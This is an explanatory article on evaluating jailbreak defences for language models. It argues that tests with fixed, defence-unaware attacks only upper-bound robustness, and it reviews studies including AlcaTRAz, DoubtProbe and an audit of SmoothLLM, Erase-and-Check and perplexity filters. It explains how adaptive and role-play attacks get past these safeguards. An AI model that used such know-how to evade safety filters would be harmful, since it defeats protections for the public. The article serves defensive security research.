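# Jailbreak defence tests that assume the attacker does not know the defence

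## What the assumption says and why evaluators make it

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as malware code or instructions for a weapon. The early ones were hand-written, often as role-play. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) recount in *JailbreaksOverTime* that from early 2023 people uploaded them to a public website, JailbreakChat, where other users voted on which ones worked. Researchers later built programs that search for jailbreaks, and have proposed many defences. To test a defence, an evaluator often runs existing jailbreaks against the defended model and counts how many succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe this as common practice in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The people who wrote those jailbreaks generally knew nothing about the defence. How useful the count is depends on what the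 evaluator let the attacker know and see, and what resources the attacker could use.

### Where a defence sits, and how evaluators score it

A developer can place a defence at several points between the user's request and the model's answer. The developer can train the model further on examples of requests to refuse. A rewriting defence instead alters the user's prompt before the model receives it, to try to disrupt the attack while keeping honest questions readable. SmoothLLM, one of six defences that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the responses.

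Filters pass or block text without changing it. Input filters check the prompt, and output filters check the answer. Some input filters are classifiers trained on known attacks. Others measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, because machine-made attack strings tend to look like gibberish. The operator can also monitor accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists disabling malicious accounts among the protections for Gemini, Google's chatbot.

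The usual score for a whole system is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. If 15 out of 500 attempts succeed, the ASR is 3%. Evaluators have to decide what counts as success, which is not always obvious. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) point out that answers range from refusal through partial help to full compliance, while many studies record only a yes or a no.

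A filter's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and its false negative rate is the share it misses. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests it flags. A filter that flags 180 of 200 attacks and 50 of 10,000 benign requests has a TPR of 90%, a false negative rate of 10% and an FPR of 0.5%. A TPR means little without the FPR, because a filter that blocks everything has a TPR of 100%, so careful evaluators fix the FPR first and then report the TPR. How low the FPR has to be depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks.

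An attack that gets past a filter can still fail, because the model may refuse. So if the operator blocks everything the filter flags, the attack success rate (ASR) on a set of attacks cannot exceed the filter's false negative rate on that set. Both rates apply only to the attacks in the set.

### Four claims in one assumption

When an evaluator reports that attackers designed their prompts independently and without inside knowledge, that description can contain four separate claims. A study may satisfy one and leave the rest untested.

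Assuming that the attacker does not know the defence can mean different things, because knowledge comes in degrees. Reš and colleagues distinguish three increasing levels. A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks against the bare model. A defence-aware attacker knows that some prompt-level defence is running but not its exact rule. A rule-aware attacker has the rule and can rework the attack against it. Their own experiments use fixed attacks, which they say measure only the defence-unaware case.

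The assumption can also mean that nobody chose the prompts using feedback from the defence. An attacker can have feedback without knowledge, for example by sending ten thousand prompts to a defence they have never heard of and keeping whatever works. Someone who has read the defence's published description but gets only one attempt has knowledge without feedback. Nasr and colleagues sort attackers by access, and even their most restricted kind can send any prompt and read the final output, as an ordinary chatbot user can. Piet and colleagues cover both knowledge and feedback in the threat model of *JailbreaksOverTime*, which assumes an attacker who is unaware of the detector or who does not shape the jailbreak to get round it.

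On another reading, the defender has not seen the attack before. Evaluators arrange this by leaving some attacks out of the data they use to build the defence. This test is demanding, and defences do fail it. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reviews evidence that detectors can perform substantially worse when the mix of attacks changes, and treats generalisation to new strategies as an open problem for deployment.

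The remaining claim is that each attacker works alone, uses one account, and shares nothing with other attackers. This matters most when the defence tracks accounts or learns from earlier attacks. The claim looks doubtful as a description of real attackers. JailbreakChat existed so that people could share jailbreaks, and by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting automated pipelines that register accounts in bulk and cycle through them.

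Not knowing the defence and not getting feedback both weaken the attacker. Testing on held-out attacks removes the advantage a defender might have had from seeing the attacks beforehand, but it doesn't give the attacker knowledge of the defence or feedback. A researcher can therefore truthfully report that a defence stopped 100% of unseen attacks even if nobody in the study tried to beat it.

### Why a static test gives only an upper bound

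The argument fits in one line. Write D for the defence, A for the set of attacks open to an attacker with a given knowledge, feedback and budget, and a₀ for the one attack that the evaluator happened to run. Then

ASR(a₀, D) ≤ max over all a in A of ASR(a, D).

One member of a set cannot exceed the set's maximum. If robustness means the share of attempts that fail under the best available attack, it follows that

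robustness(D) ≤ 1 − ASR(a₀, D).

A defence might face three possible attacks that succeed 2%, 5% and 90% of the time. An evaluator who runs only the 2% attack reports that the defence holds 98% of the time, and one who runs only the 5% attack reports 95%. Both measurements are correct, but the defence holds at most 10% of the time against someone who uses the 90% attack. Averaging the three success rates does not help, because the mean of about 32% describes an attacker who picks a method at random and never learns which one works. An attacker who tries all three on every request succeeds at least 90% of the time, and could reach 97% if the three succeed on different requests.

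The 10% is only a lower bound, because a fourth attack might do better. One high ASR is enough to show that a defence is weak against attackers who have that method, but a low ASR shows only that one method failed.

The attacker's knowledge and feedback can each add attacks to the set A but cannot remove any, so the maximum on the right-hand side can only stay the same or rise. Withholding attacks from the defender changes which a₀ the evaluator runs, and perhaps makes that a₀ a fairer choice, but it leaves A unchanged.

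Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) stated this bound early and plainly for jailbreak defences in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They score a defence by its defence success rate, which is one minus the ASR, and note that the rate under any single attack is an upper bound on the defence's underlying strength. Their experiment shows how loose the bound can be. To avoid disputes about what counts as harmful, they defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, kept 285 for testing, and trained three small open models to avoid it.

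On ordinary test questions, training with direct preference optimisation gave all three models a defence success rate of 100%. Kim and colleagues then used GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt, with full access to the model's weights. The rate fell to 3.5% or less. So they retrained the models with ten of these strings mixed into the questions and tested them on ten strings not used in the training. The rate went back up to 100%.

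GCG had produced the new strings against the earlier version of the models, before the second round of training. Testing with only those strings would have suggested that the defence generalises to unseen attacks. When Kim and colleagues ran the search again on the retrained models, the rate dropped below 9% on all of them. Defences that work on the prompt also did worse against adapted attacks. The table gives the defence success rate in per cent, first against strings optimised without considering the added defence and then against an attack adapted to it.

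| Defence | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack strings | 100.0 → 8.7 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 7.7 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100.0 → 10.2 | 100.0 → 37.5 | 99.6 → 17.9 |
| Showing examples of refusals | 0.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 6.7 | 1.8 → 0.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 6.7 | 100.0 → 24.2 |

Some of these adaptations took little work. To get past the paraphrasing defence, the attacker only needed to know that a paraphraser stood in front of the model. Others took more work. On Llama-IT, the second round of training raised the search from about 500 steps to about 2,300 and tripled the length of the string the attack needed. The defence had therefore made the attack harder, though a test on fixed strings could not have shown by how much.

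The purple experiment used small models that are now old, gave the attacker their weights, and tested a banned word rather than a dangerous capability, so its results cannot predict the attack success rate of a commercial system. They do show that a defence can score perfectly on held-out attacks and still have almost no resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defence. Output filtering worked in this setting because a filter can check for a word exactly, but nobody has an equally exact check for harm.

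### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have an old rule that a system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published it in *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal, as the second of six requirements for an army's cipher.

By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of the system, such as the tables, codebooks and machines needed to use it, rather than the key. He wrote that if too many people hold a secret system, any engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise it, even if no clerk takes bribes. He limited the requirement to standing systems that many commanders share and cannot change at will, and allowed that a few people exchanging letters for a short time could manage with much less. He also wanted the army to accept only a method that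 its schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy.

*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version of the principle, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they give their attackers knowledge of the design and ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of the attacker.

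The analogy with jailbreaks is imperfect because many jailbreak defences have no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key, which is small and replaceable. Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents be able to change the key at will, and Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this part. If an attacker learns where a jailbreak filter's boundary lies, the operator may have to retrain the filter.

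A jailbreak filter is in one way easier to keep secret than a military cipher was in 1883, because it runs on the company's own servers and no officer can lose it in the field. But it is also harder to keep secret in that the public can send requests all day, and each refusal or answer reveals a little about how the defence behaves. An evaluator who relies on secrecy should therefore explain how long they expect it to last.

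### Why evaluators use fixed attacks anyway

The first reason evaluators make this assumption is that finding attacks tailored to a defence takes a lot of money or computation. Skilled human attackers are expensive and differ in ability. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, an automated search method, takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string, whereas running a fixed list of 300 prompts takes 300 queries. Automated methods are also slow, need a lot of tuning, and often do worse than expert humans, so a research group that uses them may still not find the best attack.

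Fixed prompts are also easy to rerun. Another laboratory can use the same file to check a result, which it cannot do if the result came from a skilled red-teamer (someone with permission to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) improvising attacks. Fixed prompts make large tests practical too. Reš and colleagues tested 22 types of attack on 33 models, and few groups could run a test that size if they had to design a separate attack for each combination of attack type and model.

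Static test sets also let evaluators rank defences, because every defence faces the same prompts. Adaptive attacks differ from one defence to the next, and Nasr and colleagues, who used them to break 12 published defences fully or substantially, warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. However, a static ranking holds only for the prompts in the set. For example, one defence could have an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed prompts and 90% under the best attack, while another has 10% and 30%. The static test would rank the first defence higher, even though the second would be the better choice against a determined attacker.

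The last reason is the belief that most real attackers copy existing jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues leave out computer-optimised attacks, saying these are less common, costly to use and require expertise. They believe most jailbreaks seen in the wild are reusable and general-purpose. Google's report *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) offers some support, describing the jailbreak attempts on Gemini as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly, covering Google's findings, reported a "handful" of such cases and mentioned one type of state-linked group that had pasted in public prompts.

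More recent reports complicate this. In 2026 Google described an underground market in which services such as Xanthorox claim to run their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones, so buyers do not need to know how to jailbreak a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes attackers who invent an expert persona and a cover story to suit the task. These attackers write their own prompts, but the method is simple and does not show that they had studied a particular defence. Google can also report only the misuse it noticed, so attacks that fooled the defences are less likely to be included.

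Even if the belief is right, it supports a narrower conclusion than evaluators may want. A static test can estimate how well a defence works against people who copy today's public prompts, provided that the test set resembles what they copy. That estimate may be what an operator needs for spam or crude insults, but for help with a weapon, one capable attacker may matter more than a thousand copyists. The two groups are also connected. Piet and colleagues describe how someone discovers a successful jailbreak and others then adopt it at scale. If the discoverer adapted the prompt to a particular defence, everyone who copies it benefits from that adaptation too.

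## AlcaTRAz: a defence tested only on attacks written without it

AlcaTRAz is a defence that rewrites each prompt by inserting punctuation. Reš and colleagues, from Brno University of Technology and the software company Red Hat, described it in September 2026. They tested it with existing attack methods that do not take AlcaTRAz into account, and they state this limit.

### How the defence works

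Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording or layout, so small changes can break them. An ordinary question usually keeps its meaning after such changes. For example, "How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?" might become "How do I [get] a red wine stain;! out of a #cotton shirt?", which a model can probably still answer.

A rule sets which marks to add and where. It gives each position as a fraction of the prompt's length, so it works for short and long prompts. At each position, it puts marks before a word, after it, or on both sides. The positions must be at least four tokens apart (a token is a word or part of a word), and the added material cannot exceed 60% of the prompt's length. The rule has no randomness, so it always changes a given prompt in the same way.

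Reš and colleagues found their rule by genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. They started with 50 random rules, scored them all, and produced the next generation by combining parts of the better rules and making random changes. They repeated this for 105 generations. To score a rule, they applied it to 230 jailbreak prompts, sent the results to a model, and had a second model, the judge, rate from 0 to 10 how fully each answer complied with the harmful request. The score was

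fitness = −(sum of compliance scores) − 0.01 × (sum of relative increases in prompt length).

That takes 11,500 model calls per generation, or about 1.2 million for the whole search, plus the same number of calls to the judge. The formula has no term for benign requests. The researchers relied on the limits on added text to keep ordinary questions readable, and checked afterwards that this had worked.

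### What the attacker and the defender knew

The main test applied 22 types of attack to each of 1,120 harmful requests, 500 of them about cybersecurity. With the unmodified requests included, this made 25,760 prompts, which were run on 33 open-weight models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The judge was Gemma 3 12B, which had matched the ratings of five human annotators better than 14 other candidates. To measure how much the defence hindered honest users, the evaluation also included 1,120 short questions from Quora.

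Reš and colleagues distinguish three attackers, but their attacks were fixed, so they tested only the defence-unaware one. They call the defence-aware attacker realistic in deployment but ran no experiment for it. They treat the rule-aware attacker as the worst case and claim no robustness against it.

The defender, by contrast, knew the attack types in advance. The 230 training prompts came from ten cybersecurity requests combined with the same 22 attack types that appear in the test, so only the test requests were new. The experiment therefore does not show how AlcaTRAz would do against an unfamiliar type of attack, even one whose author knew nothing about the defence. The researchers say that the rule may need periodic retraining.

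### What the scores can support

The table compares AlcaTRAz with no defence and with three alternatives. RA-LLM randomly drops parts of the prompt, Goal Prioritization adds an instruction to put safety above helpfulness, and Llama Guard is a classifier that blocks what it labels unsafe. Higher scores are worse on harmful requests but better on benign ones.

| Defence | Mean score, harmful requests | Harmful requests scoring 8–10 | Mean score, benign requests | Model-attack combinations won |
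|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 | – |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 | 73.4% |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 | 23.5% |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 | 0.1% |

The last column uses a composite score, which adds the fall in the harmful score to the change in the benign score. On the averages above, AlcaTRAz gets 2.17 − 0.27 = 1.90 and RA-LLM gets 1.13 − 0.34 = 0.79. Reš and colleagues calculated this score for each of the 726 combinations of model and attack, and AlcaTRAz beat its three rivals in 73.4% of them. This does not mean that it stopped 73.4% of attacks.

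The most common score on harmful requests fell from 10 to 2, but the mean fell much less because the defended scores cluster near refusal and near full compliance. If a score of 8 or more counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. An attacker who adapts to the defence can do at least as well.

A low score also does not prove that the model recognised a harmful request. The judge's instructions give 1 or 2 to a barely relevant answer and 0 to no answer, so a model merely confused by the punctuation looks as safe as one that refuses. This matters because an attacker may be able to clear up the confusion by rewording the prompt.

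The same judge guided the search for the rule and graded the result, so the measured benefit may be partly specific to that judge. The paper also did not compare the rule with punctuation inserted at random under the same limits. The results show that the rule helps, but random insertion might have helped as much without the 1.2 million calls used to find it.

The evidence on benign requests is good but limited. The drop from 8.62 to 8.35 is small, and short factual questions are a large part of what people ask. But the tests did not cover programming, long documents or conversations, and a stray bracket could do more damage in code than in a short factual question.

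The experiment supports the modest claim that one fixed rule made 22 known types of attack less effective on average across many small and medium-sized open models, with little harm to answers to short questions. It did not measure what happens when someone tries to get round the rule. Random search, which builds its prompts by trial and error, held up best against the defence and still had a median score of 8. Reš and colleagues point out that an attacker could run such a search again with the defence in place, and that adaptive attacks have mostly exceeded 95% success against SmoothLLM and perplexity filters.

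### Testing the other two attackers

An operator can publish the AlcaTRAz method and keep the particular rule secret, a little like a cipher's key. A test with a defence-aware attacker would measure how much protection that secrecy gives. The attacker would know the method, could train their own rules to practise on, and would then face a rule they had never seen. The evaluator would report the ASR against the hidden rule and the number of queries the attacker used. The evaluator could also train several rules from different random starts and check whether a prompt that beats one beats the rest. If it does, neither keeping the rule secret nor replacing it after a leak would add much protection.

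To test a rule-aware attacker, the evaluator would have to run the attack search on the defended model, applying the rule to every candidate prompt before the model answers. Reš and colleagues leave this experiment to future work. The ASR at a single query budget would not show whether the defence stops the attacker or only makes the attack require more queries, so the evaluator would also need to run the same search on the undefended model and report both success rates at several budgets. In both tests, a different judge from the original should grade the final answers, since a long search can find answers that the original judge wrongly counts as successful attacks.

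### Two other ways of describing the attacker

The three-level scale has no clear place for an attacker who gets feedback without knowing the defence. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who gets feedback: they can submit any text and see the final outcome, but cannot see the model's weights or the defence's intermediate steps. The paper does not specify whether the attacker knows how the defence was designed.

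DoubtProbe is an input filter with two branches. In the first, a language model turns the prompt into a structured description, rebuilds the request from that description alone, and compares the result with the original. The filter treats missing important content as a sign that the prompt was disguised. The second branch looks for harmful intent in the original prompt. The system blocks a request if either branch flags it.

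Yin and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

sup over Q of Pr[the defence passes Q and the answer is harmful],

where Q is a prompt and "sup" means the highest value that any prompt can reach. Their main experiments do not search for that prompt. They use fixed prompts, and there DoubtProbe cut the average ASR from 23.7% to 3.3%, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.9%.

Unlike the AlcaTRAz team, they then ran three automated attackers that could revise their prompts in response to the defended system. The attackers succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. One of them, PAIR, had also supplied prompts for the fixed test, and those succeeded 4.9% of the time, compared with 10% when PAIR ran live. The live attack did better, as expected, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of requests and different criteria for success.

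The adaptive results are still not a worst case. The three programs are general-purpose attackers that were not designed around DoubtProbe's two branches. A fixed collection of role-play prompts did slightly better than any of them, with an ASR of 24.9%. A given program may not make good use of the feedback it gets.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, also assume an attacker who can only send prompts and read answers, and who uses a single message per attempt. They looked for good combinations of defences, starting with 15. They first ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and picked five strong ones. They then ran those five against the defended systems with the same query budgets as before.

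Luo and Han reran the attacks on the defended systems but did not redesign them. Four of the five attacks are fixed templates or strings. One of these is called "Adaptive", after the paper it came from, but in this study it is a single ready-made template and string. Repeating a fixed attack gives the model more chances to produce a harmful answer through random sampling, but the attack stays the same. The fifth, ReNeLLM, can vary more because it uses a language model to write new prompts. Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks by testing them on undefended models may miss those aimed at specific defences. They argue that choosing attacks against particular defences could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack on every defence would take too many resources.

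Repeated attempts make the test harder to pass. Luo and Han count a harmful request as jailbroken if any attempt within the budget succeeds, and the budgets run from 5 to 80 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 36 attempts would succeed about 84% of the time. Under this rule, their most protective combination stopped all five attacks on all 200 harmful requests on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It also rejected 7.6% of 250 benign prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. This is stronger evidence than a single attempt per prompt would give, but it covers only five attacks, which the researchers chose without looking at the defence.

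### Putting the assumptions in a form a program can read

Both papers call their attacker "black-box", and readers have to check the methods to find out that one includes attackers who learn from the defence while the other mostly repeats fixed prompts. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose fixing this by having researchers record their assumptions in machine-readable threat-model profiles. These would state details such as the attack budget, the query limit and any extra access the attacker has.

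Their description of an attacker includes the goal, the level of access, the number of queries, the use of other language models, the need to avoid detection, and whether the attack takes one message or several. Their description of a defender includes whether the attacks are known in advance and whether the defence uses fixed rules or keeps learning. Their testing software reads its settings from configuration files and rejects incompatible ones, such as an attack that needs the model's weights on a system that does not expose them. It also counts calls to helper models in the attacker's query total, so that an attack cannot appear to use few queries by relying on another model.

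Hong and colleagues treat two results as directly comparable only if the model, attack, defence, dataset, judge and relevant settings all match. Results for Llama Guard 3 show why this strictness is useful. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caused refusals on 83.4% of the harmless instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. On the same benchmark, Luo and Han found that adding it as an output filter lowered answer quality by only 4.1% on average. The two measures differ, but a system that refuses four requests in five could hardly lose so little quality, so the set-ups must have differed in some important way. A shared profile would make it easier to identify the difference.

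A profile would not make up for the missing experiment. For AlcaTRAz, it would record fixed prompts and no feedback, which Reš and colleagues already state in prose. Hong and colleagues also define the attacker's knowledge only by access to the model, as black-box, grey-box or white-box. An attacker with black-box access might never have heard of the defence, or might have its complete rule on their own computer. A profile would therefore need a separate entry for knowledge of the defence, which could reasonably take the three levels used for AlcaTRAz as its values.

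## An audit of six defences against public jailbreak prompts

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tests six defences against an attacker who knows as little as the one in the AlcaTRAz test. The auditors collected jailbreak prompts that were already public and did not adapt them to any defence. The defences' developers had tested them mainly on attacks written by programs, such as GCG's strings of near-gibberish. Most public jailbreaks are readable English, often a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The auditors call these semantic attacks because they work through the prompt's meaning.

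### How the auditors ran the test

The auditors gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub, Discord servers and academic papers, and included some they had written themselves. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

Before looking at the data, the auditors wrote down the condition each defence depends on and predicted what the results would look like if semantic attacks broke that condition. This let them test an explanation for each failure as well as count the failures.

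The audit's 13,800 records cover far fewer distinct attacks. The perplexity filter alone accounts for 3,000 records, because the auditors paired each of the 100 prompts with six models and five filter settings. Another 6,000 come from multi-turn conversations, which the auditors used to test a monitor.

### SmoothLLM needs a fragile attack

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, observed that GCG's strings usually stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt, alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are jailbroken. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. With enough copies, this cut GCG's attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

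The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee for attack strings that are "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k characters of the string change. If α is the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

which is the chance that at least half the copies are safe. With ten copies, an α of 80% gives a success probability of 99.4%, but an α of 20% gives only 3.3%. The vote helps only if the altered copies are usually safe to begin with.

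A fluent role-play doesn't meet the condition. Language models, like people, can follow a story in which one letter in ten is wrong, and the attack has no separate string for the noise to destroy. Breaking the attack would take more changes than the defence makes, so the guarantee falls to zero. The model may still refuse, but because of its training rather than the defence.

Even GCG does not fully meet the condition. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell as more characters changed, and fitted the curve

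ASR(k) ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The rate drops quickly but levels off at about 1.3% instead of reaching zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker condition, under which the attack only has to fail with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. With ε = 5%, this curve gives k = 6. The new guarantee is more realistic, but the evaluator has to estimate k and ε from a particular attack. They note that PAIR, in which a language model writes readable jailbreaks, would need a higher k.

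Robey and colleagues' results already suggested that readable attacks were harder to stop. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. Robey and colleagues call PAIR a semantic attack, while the auditors group it with GCG, so the boundary between semantic attacks and attacks like GCG is less clear than the audit suggests.

### Erase-and-Check needs a removable ending

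Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed Erase-and-Check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. In its simplest version, the defence deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. A safety filter checks the original and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds a string s to a harmful request P. Write EC for the verdict of Erase-and-Check and F for the verdict of the filter alone, where 1 means harmful and 0 means safe. Averaging over harmful requests,

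E[EC(P + s)] ≥ E[F(P)] for every s of at most d tokens.

If an attacker adds a seven-token string s to the end of a harmful request P, deleting the last seven tokens leaves exactly P, which the filter then checks. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 plain harmful requests, so Erase-and-Check must catch at least 92% of them whatever short string the attacker adds. This holds even if the attacker knows the defence, as long as they only add text at the end.

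In a semantic attack, the harmful request may run through the whole story, so deleting text from the end never leaves it in plain form. The inequality still holds, but P is now the entire story and s is empty. It guarantees only that Erase-and-Check does at least as well as the filter alone on the disguised prompt, and the filter may do badly on it.

Some jailbreaks do have a removable part, but it comes at the beginning, as a long story before a plain request. Kumar and colleagues offer a version of their defence that deletes blocks from anywhere in the prompt. For a 400-token prompt with a 300-token story, it would have to check about 75,000 shortened prompts. Each extra check takes time and makes the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With the Llama 2 filter, accuracy and running time became significantly worse when the deleted blocks could be longer than 12 tokens.

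### Perplexity filtering needs strange text

For a prompt x of t tokens, a filter's reference language model gives the perplexity

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ (from i = 1 to t) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the reference model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings score high.

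In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found that nearly 90% of about 1,400 GCG prompts scored above 1,000. Some harmless prompts also scored high, especially very short ones and those containing code or mathematics, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. They reported that in their test it flagged 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

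Prompts that people write in normal sentences already have low perplexity, but a program like GCG has to search for strings that do. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a version of GCG that included this search almost always got past a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% of its attacks got past one that scored the prompt in short windows. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested attacks hidden in emails that the model retrieves, likewise reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones.

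The auditors define a semantic jailbreak as fluent text with ordinary perplexity and no compact part whose removal would stop it from working. Any prompt that meets this definition escapes a perplexity filter and falls outside the useful part of Erase-and-Check's guarantee, so the experiment could only test whether real public jailbreaks meet it.

### Two defences that rewrite the prompt

Semantic Smoothing also takes a majority vote over altered copies, but it rewrites the copies instead of adding typing errors. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues use seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrase, translation and summary. They designed it partly for readable attacks, hoping that a summary would remove the fictional story and leave a request that the model refuses. But a faithful rewrite tends to preserve the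 attack along with the rest of the meaning. In the example they print, the summary shortens the story but keeps its fictional character.

Self-Denoised Smoothing hides random words in a prompt, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the model's answers to the completed versions. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees only for text classification, not for jailbreaks. With 30% of words hidden, Vicuna refused all the GCG prompts and 86% of the PAIR prompts that had worked without a defence. That figure fell to 68% when PAIR ran live against the defended model. The auditors expected role-play prompts to still work, because a model that can read 70% of a story can guess most of the rest.

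### What happened on single prompts

The table shows the ASR in per cent. The last row averages the two models that public prompts could jailbreak without any defence.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
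| OLMo-3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Mean of all six | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |
| Mean of Phi-4 and Granite | 40 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 32 | 47.3 | 31.5 |

The model mattered much more than the defence. Four models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, so their safety came from their own training. The auditors conclude that, against single prompts, an operator does better to choose a well-trained model than to put a defence around a weak one. But no defence could improve on those four models' results, so only Phi-4 and Granite could be used to test whether a defence helped. On those two models, the average moved by between −8.5 and +7.3 percentage points.

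Some of the changes in ASR cannot come from the defences. The perplexity detector never flagged a prompt, yet Gemma's ASR in that condition was 5% instead of zero. Erase-and-Check, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it cannot make a model more willing to answer. DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 11% must therefore reflect random variation in the answers, errors by the judge, or a difference in how the auditors built the defence. The same problem affects the six-model average for Erase-and-Check, which barely changes because a combined fall of 17 points on Phi-4 and Granite almost cancels a combined rise of 16 points on three other models.

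The auditors emphasise SmoothLLM's result on Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38%. They suggest that character noise disrupts the surface features Phi-4 uses to recognise requests it should refuse. They predict that more noise would make the problem worse, but they did not test this. SmoothLLM's majority vote could also raise the rate on its own. If a model complies with a prompt 70% of the time, a strict majority of ten independent answers will be jailbroken about 85% of the time. A vote over ten unaltered copies of the prompt would have separated the two explanations. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the p-value is about 0.03 without correction for the 30 combinations of model and defence.

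The largest change in the table is the drop in Granite's ASR from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing, which remains statistically significant after correction for 30 comparisons. The auditors treat it as noise because Phi-4's ASR rose by 12 points under the same defence. But the evidence that the defence helped Granite is much stronger than the evidence that it, or SmoothLLM, harmed Phi-4. About 7% of the Self-Denoised Smoothing runs ended in errors, which adds some uncertainty.

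For Erase-and-Check, the auditors deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average). The ASR was 13.16% at all three settings, as they had predicted. The exact tie suggests that they scored the same set of answers three times, since fresh answers would normally vary a little. If so, the three results count as a single experiment, though they still show that deeper deletion caught no additional jailbreaks.

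One Erase-and-Check result is hard to reconcile with the published method. In 283 records, every shortened version of the prompt was labelled "unsafe", yet the auditors count 91 of these records as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If the filter had judged every version unsafe, it would have blocked all of them. The label may describe the model's answers instead of the filter's verdicts, in which case it is little evidence of how well the filter worked.

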